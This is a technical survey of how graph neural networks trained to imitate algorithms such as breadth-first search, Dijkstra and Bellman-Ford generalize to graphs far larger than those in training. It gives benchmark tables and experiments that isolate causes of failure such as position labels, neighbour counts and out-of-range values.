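Networks trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes almost never get a whole 1,600-node graph right. On breadth-first search at that size, the best baseline in SALSA-CLRS finds the correct parent for 99.2% of nodes but gets only 0.4% of graphs entirely right. On shortest paths with edge lengths, most baselines fail on nearly every graph at 80 nodes. Other networks have made no errors on inputs of a thousand nodes or on searches 400 steps deep, but only on simple tasks and with help from their design.

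Inputs this large are impractical in the CLRS-30 format, which connects every node to every other. Minder and colleagues report that a dataset of 1,000 such graphs with 1,600 nodes each does not fit in 64 GB of memory. Their sparse version can process a graph of 32,768 nodes in under 8 GB of graphics memory. In the networks that lead CLRS-30 in 2026, the computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so going from 16 nodes to 1,600 multiplies it by a million.

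### The SALSA-CLRS benchmark

Four of the six tasks come from CLRS-30. The other two come from distributed computing, where many machines run an algorithm together by exchanging messages.

| Task | Required output |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Each node's parent in a search from the source |
| Depth-first search | Each node's parent in a search from node 0 |
| Dijkstra | The next node on each node's shortest path back to the source |
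| Maximum spanning tree | Each node's parent in the tree with the greatest total edge weight |
| Maximal independent set | A set of nodes with no two adjacent, to which no other node can be added |
| Eccentricity | The greatest distance from the source to any node, as a single number |

In the first four tasks, the correct pointer always leads to a neighbour, so the decoder only has to score edges in the graph. The benchmark leaves out topological sort, in which a node may have to point to one it shares no edge with. The decoder would then have to score every pair of nodes.

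The independent set algorithm gives each node a random number. A node joins the set if its number is lower than those of all its neighbours. That node and its neighbours then drop out, and the remaining nodes repeat the process. The random numbers are part of the input, so each input has one correct answer to learn. For eccentricity, the source sends out a count that grows by one at each hop, and the nodes then pass the largest count back.

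The benchmark has three families of graphs. Its Erdős–Rényi graphs are much sparser than those in CLRS-30, with an edge probability just high enough to keep the graph connected:

$$p = c\,\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes and $c$ is a random number between 1 and 2. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each node connects to its 4, 6 or 8 nearest neighbours, and a small share of the edges then move to random nodes. Delaunay graphs join random points in the plane into a mesh of triangles, so nodes have fewer than six neighbours on average. Networks train on 10,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. The test sets cover all three families at 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes.

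Minder and colleagues tested three processors, all with maximum aggregation. GIN, the simplest, merges the neighbours' vectors directly. RecGNN first computes a message from the vectors at both ends of each edge. Both then use a gated recurrent unit, which learns how much of the old state to keep. PGN, the pointer graph network from the CLRS baselines, also computes a message for each edge but has no such gate.

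Each cell in the table gives the node-level score followed by graph accuracy, both as percentages averaged over five runs on Erdős–Rényi graphs. For the independent set, the node-level score is F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included nodes. Plain accuracy would overstate the performance of a network that left most nodes out.

| Task and network | Hints | 16 nodes | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
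|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, GIN | No | 100.0 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 84.3 | 99.3 / 57.5 | 98.0 / 2.2 | 98.0 / 0.1 |
| | Yes | 98.8 / 92.5 | 95.3 / 59.4 | 95.1 / 37.8 | 86.9 / 0.9 | 86.5 / 0.0 |
| Breadth-first search, PGN | No | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 88.7 | 99.5 / 54.9 | 99.0 / 0.2 | 98.9 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 88.1 | 99.6 / 66.3 | 98.7 / 0.2 | 98.5 / 0.0 |
| Breadth-first search, RecGNN | No | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 87.9 | 99.5 / 55.8 | 99.3 / 4.6 | 99.2 / 0.4 |
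| | Yes | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.6 / 81.7 | 99.3 / 49.6 | 99.0 / 1.8 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Dijkstra, GIN | No | 98.0 / 73.4 | 89.8 / 0.2 | 84.3 / 0.0 | 75.8 / 0.0 | 72.8 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 95.2 / 49.8 | 62.4 / 0.0 | 53.3 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 0.0 | 36.9 / 0.0 |
| Dijkstra, PGN | No | 99.6 / 94.6 | 98.6 / 37.8 | 97.2 / 5.2 | 94.1 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 99.3 / 89.5 | 94.2 / 3.3 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 87.1 / 0.0 | 84.5 / 0.0 |
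| Dijkstra, RecGNN | No | 98.5 / 81.7 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 76.0 / 0.3 | 63.7 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 98.0 / 73.8 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 | 17.7 / 0.0 | 16.4 / 0.0 |
| Independent set, GIN | No | 61.2 / 6.2 | 48.2 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 0.0 | 29.5 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 52.1 / 3.3 | 26.8 / 0.0 | 29.4 / 0.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 18.3 / 0.0 |
| Independent set, PGN | No | 99.6 / 98.8 | 99.1 / 89.2 | 98.9 / 74.1 | 96.4 / 10.7 | 97.3 / 2.0 |
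| | Yes | 99.6 / 98.6 | 98.8 / 88.9 | 98.7 / 76.2 | 96.4 / 18.0 | 97.4 / 5.2 |
| Independent set, RecGNN | No | 87.7 / 56.1 | 76.5 / 5.5 | 78.5 / 0.8 | 61.8 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 0.0 |
| | Yes | 84.9 / 44.1 | 73.5 / 2.6 | 74.4 / 0.1 | 51.8 / 0.0 | 60.1 / 0.0 |

On breadth-first search, graph accuracy falls to between 38% and 66% at 160 nodes and below 5% at 800, while most node-level scores change little. At 800 nodes, PGN's node-level accuracy of 99.0% means an average of eight wrong pointers per graph. Graph accuracy falls earlier on Dijkstra's algorithm, where only PGN without hints gets more than 7% of graphs right at 80 nodes. PGN holds up longest on the independent set task, where it still solves about three quarters of the 160-node graphs.

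Results are worse on two other tasks than on any of these. On the spanning tree, the best graph accuracy falls from 79.2% at 16 nodes to 2.0% at 80. On depth-first search, no network gets any 80-node graph right. Even at 16 nodes, PGN without hints averages only 18.4% on this task, with a standard deviation of 37.7 points, so one of its five runs must have been far better than the rest.

Hints usually made the results worse. The largest drop was on Dijkstra at 80 nodes, where RecGNN's node-level score fell from 86.8% without hints to 32.9% with them. Hints made little difference for PGN on breadth-first search and the independent set.

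The type of graph can matter more than its size. At 80 nodes, PGN without hints solves 88.7% of Erdős–Rényi graphs on breadth-first search, but only 35.1% of Delaunay graphs and 13.1% of Watts–Strogatz graphs. On the independent set task at 800 nodes, it does better on Delaunay graphs (41.2%) than on Erdős–Rényi graphs (10.7%). An accuracy figure for 1,600 nodes therefore means little without the task and graph type.

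### More nodes do not always mean more steps

A search takes as many steps as the distance from the source to its farthest node, called the source's eccentricity. In random graphs this distance grows very slowly with the number of nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi measured mean eccentricities of 2.6 to 4.1 on the benchmark's Erdős–Rényi graphs between 16 and 800 nodes, so fifty times as many nodes add only one or two steps.

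The reason is that each hop multiplies the number of nodes reached. If a node has $d$ neighbours on average, about $d^k$ nodes lie within $k$ hops, so covering the graph takes roughly

$$k \approx \frac{\ln n}{\ln d}$$

hops, plus a little more for the last few nodes. With $c = 1.5$, the benchmark's formula gives about 4 neighbours at 16 nodes and 10 at 800, so the estimate rises only from 1.9 to 2.9.

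In a Delaunay graph, the search spreads across a plane instead, and the number of nodes within $k$ hops grows roughly with $k^2$, so depth grows with the square root of the number of nodes. The measured mean depth is 17 at 800 nodes and would be about 24 at 1,600 if it followed this square-root growth.

99% of the training graphs that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi drew were at most five hops deep, and none was deeper than eight. An 800-node Erdős–Rényi graph needs no more steps than the training graphs did, yet PGN gets only 0.2% of these graphs right on breadth-first search. Those errors must have causes other than depth, such as the larger number of neighbours or the larger number of chances to make a mistake. Delaunay graphs come closer to isolating the effect of depth, because their nodes have about as many neighbours as those in the larger training graphs. At 800 nodes, PGN's node-level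 score is 53.6% on Delaunay graphs and 99.0% on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

Depth also helps to explain the eccentricity scores, because the correct output on this task is the depth itself. PGN without hints is right on every Erdős–Rényi graph up to 800 nodes, where the typical answer is about 4, a number common in training. On Delaunay graphs it falls from 100% at 80 nodes to 76.9% at 160 and zero at 800. The typical answer for those 800-node graphs is 17, while no training graph had an answer above 8. Minder and colleagues suggest that results on this task may be poor because the model has to output larger numbers. It is less clear why PGN drops to 64.6% on Erdős–Rényi graphs of 1,600 nodes, which should be barely deeper than those of 800.

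But great depth does not always cause errors. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested their own network on mazes with an eccentricity of 403, fifty times the depth of the deepest training graph. The network predicted every parent pointer correctly with all 23 seeds. The same networks averaged only 58.1% on 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs about four hops deep, because they also used each node's number of neighbours as an input. Versions without that input scored 100%.

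Their network had a simpler task than the SALSA-CLRS baselines. It only had to mark which nodes the search had reached, and a fixed rule then computed each node's parent from the timing of the marks. After each step, the network also received its own marks back as exact zeros and ones, so small numerical errors in them could not build up over 400 steps.

### Networks that reach a thousand nodes

Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *Flood and Echo Net*, trained networks on 10 nodes and tested them on 100 and 1,000. They used three tasks with yes-or-no answers:

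- **Prefix sum:** the nodes form a path and each holds a bit. Every node must output the sum of all bits up to its own, modulo 2. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give 1, 1, 0, 1.
- **Distance:** each node must say whether its distance from a marked node is even.
- **Path finding:** each node of a random tree must say whether it lies on the path between two marked nodes.

All three require information from the far end of the graph. An ordinary message-passing network moves information one hop per round, so it needs at least as many rounds as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. It also sends messages in both directions along every edge in each round. A path of 1,000 nodes therefore takes about 1,000 rounds and two million messages.

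A flood-and-echo network updates nodes in order of their distance from one node, the origin. During the flood, messages move outward, and each node updates only when messages arrive from nodes closer to the origin. During the echo, messages return from the farthest nodes to the origin. One phase, consisting of a flood and an echo, crosses the whole graph with about 2,000 messages on the same path. It still takes about 2,000 successive updates, so it saves messages without shortening the computation. In the implementation that Mathys and colleagues timed, two phases on a 100-node path took about six times as long as RecGNN.

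Each cell below gives the node-level score followed by graph accuracy, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Prefix sum, 100 | Distance, 100 | Distance, 1,000 | Path finding, 100 | Path finding, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 53 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 91 / 4 | 95 / 0 |
| PGN | 52 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 89 / 1 | 96 / 0 |
| RecGNN | 93 / 66 | 95 / 45 | 78 / 0 | 99 / 93 | 99 / 79 |
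| Flood and echo, random origin | 100 / 99 | 82 / 1 | 58 / 0 | 97 / 77 | 98 / 48 |
| Flood and echo, origin at a marked node | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 89 |

The paper's summary table swaps the distance and path-finding scores. This report follows the paper's fuller tables, which fit the tasks better. Guessing whether a distance is even is right half the time, which is close to the 50% and 53% scores at 1,000 nodes. In path finding, few nodes of a large tree lie on the path, so answering "no" for every node already gives a high node-level score.

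GIN's prefix-sum score is almost exactly the maximum possible for the number of rounds it ran. It ran five rounds at every size because it became unstable with more. After five rounds, only the first six nodes on the path can have received all the bits they need, and predictions for the rest can be no better than chance. That limits the score to at most 80% at 10 nodes and 53% at 100, and GIN scored 78% and 53%. PGN and RecGNN both ran 1.2 rounds per node, enough to cover any of the graphs, yet PGN did no better than GIN on this task at 100 nodes. A network therefore needs enough rounds, but it also has to learn an update that still works when repeated many times.

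RecGNN often generalized to graphs a hundred times the training size. On path finding at 1,000 nodes, it solved 79% of graphs on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across runs. All runs were perfect at 10 nodes, but the spread at 1,000 shows that some had learned a rule that works at that size and at least one had not.

Flood and echo from a marked node has the best scores, but it relies on ordinary code to compute every node's distance from the origin before the network runs. Those distances set the order in which nodes update. On the distance task, a node at distance 3 updates straight after its neighbours at distance 2, so the network only has to learn to flip a bit. With a random origin, the order no longer matches the task, and the node-level score at 1,000 nodes drops from 100% to 58%.

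The same design gave mixed results on SALSA-CLRS. With one phase and no hints, it solved breadth-first search on 95.1% of 160-node Erdős–Rényi graphs, compared with 55% to 58% for the baselines without hints, but on only 6.1% of 1,600-node graphs. Here, too, the waking order already separates a node's possible parents from its other neighbours. It solved Dijkstra on only 1.0% of 80-node graphs, far fewer than PGN, although Mathys and colleagues found that more phases improved its scores on Dijkstra and the independent set.

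### Deciding how many steps to run

Larger inputs often take more steps, and the number of steps has to be chosen somehow. In the standard CLRS and SALSA-CLRS tests, the network gets the reference algorithm's step count.

Supplying the step count can reveal part of the answer. In breadth-first search, it shows how far away the farthest node is. In the eccentricity task, the flood takes as many steps as the greatest distance and the echo takes about as many again, so a network could estimate the answer by counting its steps, without looking at the graph. It is unknown whether PGN does this, but the supplied count makes its perfect scores up to 800 nodes weaker evidence of generalization. Outside a benchmark, the count would come from running the algorithm that the network is supposed to replace.

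A termination network, like the one in the 2019 design by Veličković and colleagues, removes this dependence, but it must then also stop at the right time on larger inputs. Mathys and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier network that activates nodes one at a time, because it must learn when to finish as well as what to compute. In a search, stopping too early leaves the farthest nodes without parents, even if the update rule is good.

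Fixed rules, such as RecGNN's 1.2 rounds per node, set the number of rounds from the input size. This suits insertion sort, where the length of the list determines the number of insertions. Sorting also seems to tolerate different choices, since four step-count rules gave scores between 89.7% and 91.1% at 64 elements. For graph search, a size-based rule has to allow enough rounds for the deepest possible graph, so under RecGNN's rule an 800-node Erdős–Rényi graph that needs about four rounds would get 960.

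Even this many extra steps do no harm if they leave the finished answer unchanged. Once breadth-first search has reached every node, repeating the exact update changes nothing, but a learned update may not have this property. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi guarantee it for the marks that record which nodes have been reached. These marks can switch on but never off, so extra steps cannot undo a finished search.

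An equilibrium model makes this stability the stopping rule. Instead of running the processor $P$ a set number of times, it looks for a state $h^*$ that the processor leaves unchanged on input $x$:

$$h^* = P(h^*, x)$$

Georgiev and colleagues (2024) solve for the output as a fixed point of the processor. They don't need a step count, but the solver has to converge to the correct fixed point on inputs larger than those in training.

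The second condition can fail even for an exact rule. Suppose the five-node graph from the first section gains a sixth node with no edges. The correct final marks are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the search update leaves them unchanged. But it also leaves 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 unchanged, which wrongly marks the sixth node as reached. The update gives the correct answer only from the correct starting state, so an equilibrium model has to learn either a processor that rules out the false solution or a procedure that avoids it.

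### Thinking for longer, and overthinking

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) also tested extra steps, outside graph networks, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They noted that a person who can solve small mazes can solve much larger ones by spending more time. An ordinary feed-forward network cannot do this because its number of layers is fixed. They therefore used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, trained them on easy problems and ran them for more iterations on harder ones. The networks extrapolated to harder instances in tests on prefix sums, mazes and chess problems.

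Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe a limit of the method, which they call "overthinking", in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. On much harder problems, the network needs many more iterations than it had in training, and its behaviour degenerates as they accumulate. Training only rewards a good answer after a limited number of iterations, so the network can still spoil that answer in later ones.

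The first of the two proposed changes is a recall connection, which gives the network the original problem again at every iteration. The CLRS and SALSA-CLRS baselines also do this.

The second change is a progressive loss. During training, the network runs for a random number of iterations and then for some more, and only the later iterations are used to update the weights. Since the network is not given the number of earlier iterations, it has to learn an update that improves a partial solution at whatever stage it has reached, rather than one tied to a particular iteration. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi point out that the original experiments never separate the effect of the random starting point from the effect of excluding the earlier iterations from the weight updates.

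They also tried the progressive loss on breadth-first search, using deep, dense test graphs on which some of their networks fail by marking nodes as reached too early. Of 23 seeds, 17 were exact on these graphs with standard training and 18 with the progressive loss. A related remedy, starting each run from a random state, raised the number to 22 but lowered the node-level score on 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs from 58.1% to 53.8%. Their network already used recall, receiving its input again at every step, so recall had not prevented the problem either.

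These failures also differ from overthinking, because running many iterations was not enough to cause them. All 23 seeds were exact on the mazes, which took about 400 steps, while the failures appeared on graphs with far fewer steps and more neighbours per node.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer a broader explanation, that recurrent models fail on longer inputs because they enter internal states they never reached in training. On this account, step count matters only because a longer run has more chances to enter unfamiliar states, and an unusual input could lead to one much sooner. This would also explain why random starting states can help, since the network then trains on a wider range of states.

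Other recent models that can repeat a block more often at test time limit how far back gradients travel during training. Geiping and colleagues (2025) train through only the last eight iterations, and Wang and colleagues (2025) use a one-step approximation at the final updates. Suleymanzade and colleagues (2026) conjecture that blocking gradients between steps makes shortcuts harder to learn, because training can no longer adjust an early step to suit a later one. Viakhirev and colleagues (2026) relate the benefit of extra iterations to whether repeating the update makes the state settle, drift or do something in between.

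## Which changes that come with size cause the errors?

A larger input has more nodes and usually more neighbours per node. The algorithm also takes more steps, sums and distances can be larger, and position labels are closer together. These changes occur together, and any of them could cause errors.

Experiments that change one factor at a time show that networks fail on different tasks for different reasons. Extra nodes cause the most errors in depth-first search, while extra neighbours cause the most in Prim's spanning-tree algorithm. In breadth-first search, a network that is otherwise exact on graphs 400 hops deep can fail when it is given an input the algorithm doesn't need.

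### Position labels

CLRS-30 gives every node a number that records its position. Node $i$ of $n$ gets the label

$$\text{pos}_i = \frac{i-1}{n}$$

The labels always run from 0 to just below 1, so they get closer together as the graph grows. Consecutive labels are 0.0625 apart at 16 nodes and about 0.0156 apart at 64. Some tasks need the labels only to tell nodes apart, but in others the answer depends on their order. Depth-first search, for example, starts at the lowest-numbered node and always moves to the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour, so the network has to compare labels correctly.

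Mahdavi and colleagues isolated this effect by cutting small graphs out of large ones. They took a network with perfect accuracy on 16-node depth-first search and tested it on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, keeping the edges between those nodes. The network failed, even though these graphs are no larger than the training graphs and come from the same distribution. The only difference is that their labels stop at 0.23 instead of 0.94.

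A network can do well in training by relying on the constant gap of 0.0625 between consecutive labels, but that gap is different at any other graph size. To prevent this, Mahdavi and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced labels in about half of the training graphs with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted to keep the same order. Random labels in every graph would have slowed training. The test graphs kept their evenly spaced labels.

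They also tried replacing the numerical label with one bit for each ordered pair of nodes, set to 1 if the first node comes before the second. This removes the shift entirely because the bits look the same in a graph of any size, but the network must pass messages between all pairs of nodes to use them. The table gives node-level scores at 64 nodes, in percent.

| Task | Graph edges only, even labels | Graph edges only, random labels | All pairs, even labels | All pairs, random labels | All pairs, order bits |
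|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum subarray | 26.6 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| Matrix chain multiplication | 80.7 | 92.1 | 65.2 | 91.5 | 80.9 |
| Depth-first search | 25.4 | 31.7 | 15.1 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| Topological sort | 82.6 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Naive string matching | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

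Label spacing explains much of the loss on maximum subarray and matrix chain multiplication. It explains little of the loss on depth-first search, which reaches only 28.2% even with order bits that never shift. Part of that loss may come from the bits, because the network has to work out the full order from pairwise comparisons. Across all 24 distinct tasks, random labels raised the average by only 1.9 points.

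The same idea works for transformers, which also need position labels. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) reports that random position labels raised accuracy on longer inputs by 12.0% on average and by up to 43.5%.

### More nodes or more neighbours

In CLRS-30, nodes in larger graphs also have more neighbours. At an edge probability of 0.5, the average rises from 7.5 neighbours in a 16-node graph to 31.5 in a 64-node graph. A lower score at 64 nodes could therefore come from the larger number of nodes or the larger number of neighbours.

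Mahdavi and colleagues separated the effect of more nodes from that of more neighbours per node by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. In one dataset, the number of nodes doubled from 16 in training to 32 in the test, while every node kept four neighbours. In another, all graphs had 32 nodes and the number of neighbours doubled from four to eight. In a third, both doubled. The networks trained without hints on 100,000 graphs, and each test set had 1,000 graphs.

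The table gives the node-level score followed by graph accuracy, in percent. The first column of results is the node-level score on 16-node graphs like those in training.

| Task | 16 nodes, 4 neighbours | More nodes | More neighbours | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 99.9 / 97.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 100.0 | 99.9 / 98.2 | 99.8 / 94.4 | 99.8 / 95.1 |
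| Bellman-Ford | 99.8 | 99.6 / 87.5 | 99.4 / 83.0 | 99.5 / 84.9 |
| Strongly connected components | 99.8 | 94.2 / 64.4 | 96.2 / 75.6 | 94.5 / 65.6 |
| Topological sort | 99.9 | 93.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 81.0 | 94.3 / 54.1 |
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 81.8 / 3.7 | 98.9 / 81.6 | 74.6 / 0.1 |
| Prim | 98.4 | 95.3 / 53.2 | 85.7 / 4.5 | 87.0 / 6.7 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 86.6 | 64.5 / 0.0 | 52.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 |
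| Kruskal | 62.2 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 0.0 | 49.8 / 0.0 |

Depth-first search and Prim's algorithm show opposite patterns. On depth-first search, the networks get 81.6% of graphs right when only the number of neighbours per node doubles, but 3.7% when only the number of nodes doubles. One likely reason is that the networks ran for 32 rounds at every size, although a graph with twice as many nodes needs a search about twice as long.

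On Prim's algorithm, the neural reasoner gets 53.2% of graphs right when the graphs have more nodes, but only 4.5% when each node has more neighbours. The algorithm builds a spanning tree by repeatedly adding the lowest-weight edge that connects the tree to a new node, so doubling the number of neighbours roughly doubles the number of edges to compare at each step.

The results for Kruskal's algorithm and Floyd-Warshall are less informative about the effect of size, because the networks had not learned either algorithm well even at 16 nodes. The node-level score for Kruskal's algorithm was only 62.2% at that size, and doubling the number of nodes lowered it by just half a point.

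Doubling both the number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node usually reduced accuracy about as much as the worse of the two changes alone. Depth-first search was the clearest exception, with graph accuracy falling from 3.7% to 0.1%. Accuracy on breadth-first search was perfect when both doubled but slightly lower when only the number of nodes did, perhaps because extra neighbours shorten the search.

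These scores also show how errors are distributed. The next table compares the results for more nodes with the score expected if errors were independent, which is $p^{32}$ for a node-level score of $p$. The last column divides the average number of wrong nodes per graph by the share of graphs with any error, which gives the average number of wrong nodes in those graphs.

| Task | Forecast graph accuracy | Observed | Wrong nodes per failed graph |
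|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97% | 97.8% | 1.1 |
| Bellman-Ford | 87% | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Prim | 22% | 53.2% | 3.2 |
| Strongly connected components | 15% | 64.4% | 5.2 |
| Depth-first search | 0.2% | 3.7% | 6.1 |

On Bellman-Ford, a graph with errors usually has only one wrong pointer, and assuming that errors are independent predicts the share of entirely correct graphs almost exactly. On Prim's algorithm, errors cluster, which would make sense if one wrong choice early in the run leads to others later. Over half of the graphs are entirely correct, whereas independence predicts about a fifth. A network with 95% node-level accuracy can therefore get more whole graphs right than that score suggests. Clustering doesn't ensure high whole-graph accuracy, though. When nodes have more neighbours, only 4.5% of graphs are entirely correct on Prim's algorithm.

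No general rule yet predicts which of these changes will reduce a given network's accuracy. Theorems link failures on larger inputs to changes in the local structure around each node, but *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question which measurable properties of a graph control transfer between sizes.

### Numbers outside the training range

Some algorithms carry running totals that can exceed anything in the training data. Bellman-Ford keeps the shortest distance found so far to each node $v$ and updates it with

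$$d_v \leftarrow \min\left(d_v,\ \min_{u \in N_v}\,(d_u + w_{uv})\right)$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$. If a graph has longer paths than the training graphs, the network must add and compare distances it has rarely or never met.

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) tested a simplified pointer graph network on sparser graphs than it was trained on. They removed every non-linear operation except the maximum over incoming messages, which is enough to represent Bellman-Ford because a minimum is the negative of a maximum of negatives. The training graphs had an edge probability of 0.5 and edge lengths between 0 and 1. At an edge probability of 0.25, there are fewer routes to choose from. The average distance between nodes rose from 0.15 to 1.1, and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%.

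Then they multiplied all edge lengths in the sparser graphs by the same factor to bring distances back towards the training range. This doesn't change which paths are shortest, so the correct answers stay the same. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the loss had come from the size of the numbers, not the sparser structure. Consistent with this explanation, the error rate rose steadily for predicted distances between 0.75 and 1.5, and every prediction above 1.5 was wrong.

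The experiment changed density rather than size, and the two can affect distances differently. At a fixed edge probability, extra nodes add routes and tend to shorten paths, but in the Delaunay graphs of SALSA-CLRS they lengthen paths, so the same problem could arise there.

Mirjanić and colleagues found that the network is also weak at choosing between routes of nearly equal length. Only about 1% of nodes never had the right pointer. Nearly all the wrong final pointers had been right at an earlier step and then changed, whereas the exact algorithm never replaces a correct pointer. In one 10-node example, every pointer the network had set was correct until the last step, when three of them switched to the wrong route. The predicted lengths of the competing routes were 1.69 and 1.60, 1.41 and 1.45, and 1.79 and 1.71. A larger graph with more routes to each node should produce more of these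 near-ties.

They attribute this weakness to the maximum. During training, a maximum passes the correction signal only to the largest message, so the network gets no signal about a close runner-up that should have won. They replaced it with a softmax, a weighted average in which larger messages get much larger weights:

$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_{ji}/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_{ki}/T}}\, m_{ji}$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is the message from node $j$ to node $i$, and the temperature $T$ was 0.01. If two messages are 0.50 and 0.49, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so training corrects both. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, the larger message gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the result is almost identical to the maximum. The softmax raised accuracy on the sparser graphs to 96.5%.

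One proposal for out-of-range values is to multiply the node vectors by 0.9 after every step to shrink them back towards the familiar range. With this change, the answers on Bellman-Ford were right for almost all nodes with a predicted distance below 1 and wrong for almost all nodes above 1.2. That could help a user decide which answers to discard, but the large distances remained wrong.

The evidence that either remedy helps more generally is weak. Mirjanić and colleagues tested them on all thirty CLRS-30 tasks with Triplet-GMPNN, using five runs per task. The softmax beat the unmodified network on 15 tasks, the shrinking on 10, and the combination on 11. They report an improvement on most tasks because at least one modified version had the top score on 19 of the 30. But if all four versions were equally good, one of the three modified ones would have the top score by chance on 22 or 23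 tasks. Some individual changes were large, such as a rise from 8.6% to 32.5% on Floyd-Warshall with both remedies and a fall from 42.8% to 16.3% on heapsort.

Triplet-GMPNN handled out-of-range distances without any remedy, so failure on them depends on the processor, and using a better one can prevent it.

### Premature floods

Breadth-first search does not compute totals that grow with the input, but the vectors that a network carries from step to step can still become inaccurate. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that networks usually fail to keep such internal calculations correct when inputs differ greatly from the training data.

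Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced one such failure in detail, using their network that marks the nodes a search has reached. The network's inputs include each node's number of neighbours divided by 8. It stores 128 numbers for each node, which a gated recurrent unit updates. They trained the network with 23 different random seeds on 6,000 SALSA-CLRS graphs of 4 to 16 nodes.

To test depth and density together, they built chains of cliques, which are groups of nodes where every pair is joined by an edge. Each clique had 16 nodes, and two random edges joined it to the next. The longest chains had 64 cliques and 1,024 nodes, with a mean search depth of 77 steps and about 15 neighbours per node.

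Six of the 23 networks failed on the long chains, all in the same way. They were exact at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. In one example, the network was exact until step 16 and had marked every node in the graph by step 17. The six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early, and no nodes too late. The parents depend on when nodes are marked, so marking nodes early can produce wrong parents even though the search eventually reaches every node.

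All six networks had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. The fault could not show up there because the searches are so short. After step 5, only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were still waiting to be reached, so a network that drifts towards marking every node as reached is almost never wrong in the later steps of these searches.

Depth alone did not trigger the floods. The six networks made no errors on chains of 64 cliques with 4 or 8 nodes each, although these searches were 68 and 83 steps deep. They failed only when the cliques had 16 nodes.

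To locate the fault, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset the carried vectors to zero every four steps but kept the marks, without changing the weights. This repaired five of the six networks and harmed none of the other 17. The sixth had already flooded by step 5, too soon for the resets to help. Clearing the vectors loses no necessary information, because the marks contain everything required for breadth-first search.

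### The neighbour count as trigger

The number of neighbours caused these errors. In training, its scaled value averaged 0.62 and was at most 1.38 for 99% of nodes, and only one node reached the maximum of 1.88. In the chains of 16-node cliques, every node had a value of at least 1.88.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed the cause by overwriting this input in the trained networks. Setting it to 1.0 for every node, whatever the true count, made every network exact on all 21 test sets, including the 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs on which the networks had averaged 58.1%. Setting it to 0.5 worked equally well.

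They also ran the test in reverse, on the sparse mazes that every network had solved with the true count. When they set the input to 1.9, all six faulty networks flooded and marked at least 90% of nodes too early within 150 steps. The networks flooded sooner at higher values. One flooded after 48 steps at 1.6, 16 at 1.9, 4 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0.

Five of the six networks that had passed the original test had the same weakness at a higher threshold, and flooded once the input reached between 2.2 and 2.9. They had passed because the input on the chains never got that high.

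### Does the network count steps?

If the network starts marking every node as reached after a certain number of steps, the carried vectors may encode a step count that triggers the marking once it is high enough. The network would then eventually fail on any sufficiently long search. Alternatively, the vectors may drift towards "reached" only while the neighbour count is unusually high, in which case long searches would be safe as long as the inputs resembled the training data.

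Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi distinguished these explanations by setting the neighbour input to a typical value for the first $k$ steps and then switching to the true one. Suppose a network normally floods at step $t^*$. If it counts, the typical steps add to the count, and the flood comes at step $t^*$ or straight after the switch, whichever is later. If it drifts, nothing happens until the switch, and the flood is delayed by the full $k$ steps:

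$$t_{\text{count}} = \max(t^*,\ k+1), \qquad t_{\text{drift}} = t^* + k$$

The table gives the median step at which each of the six networks flooded after 32 typical steps.

| Normal flood step | Predicted if counting | Predicted if drifting | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| 10 | 33 | 42 | 38 |
| 16 | 33 | 48 | 40 |
| 23 | 33 | 55 | 50 |
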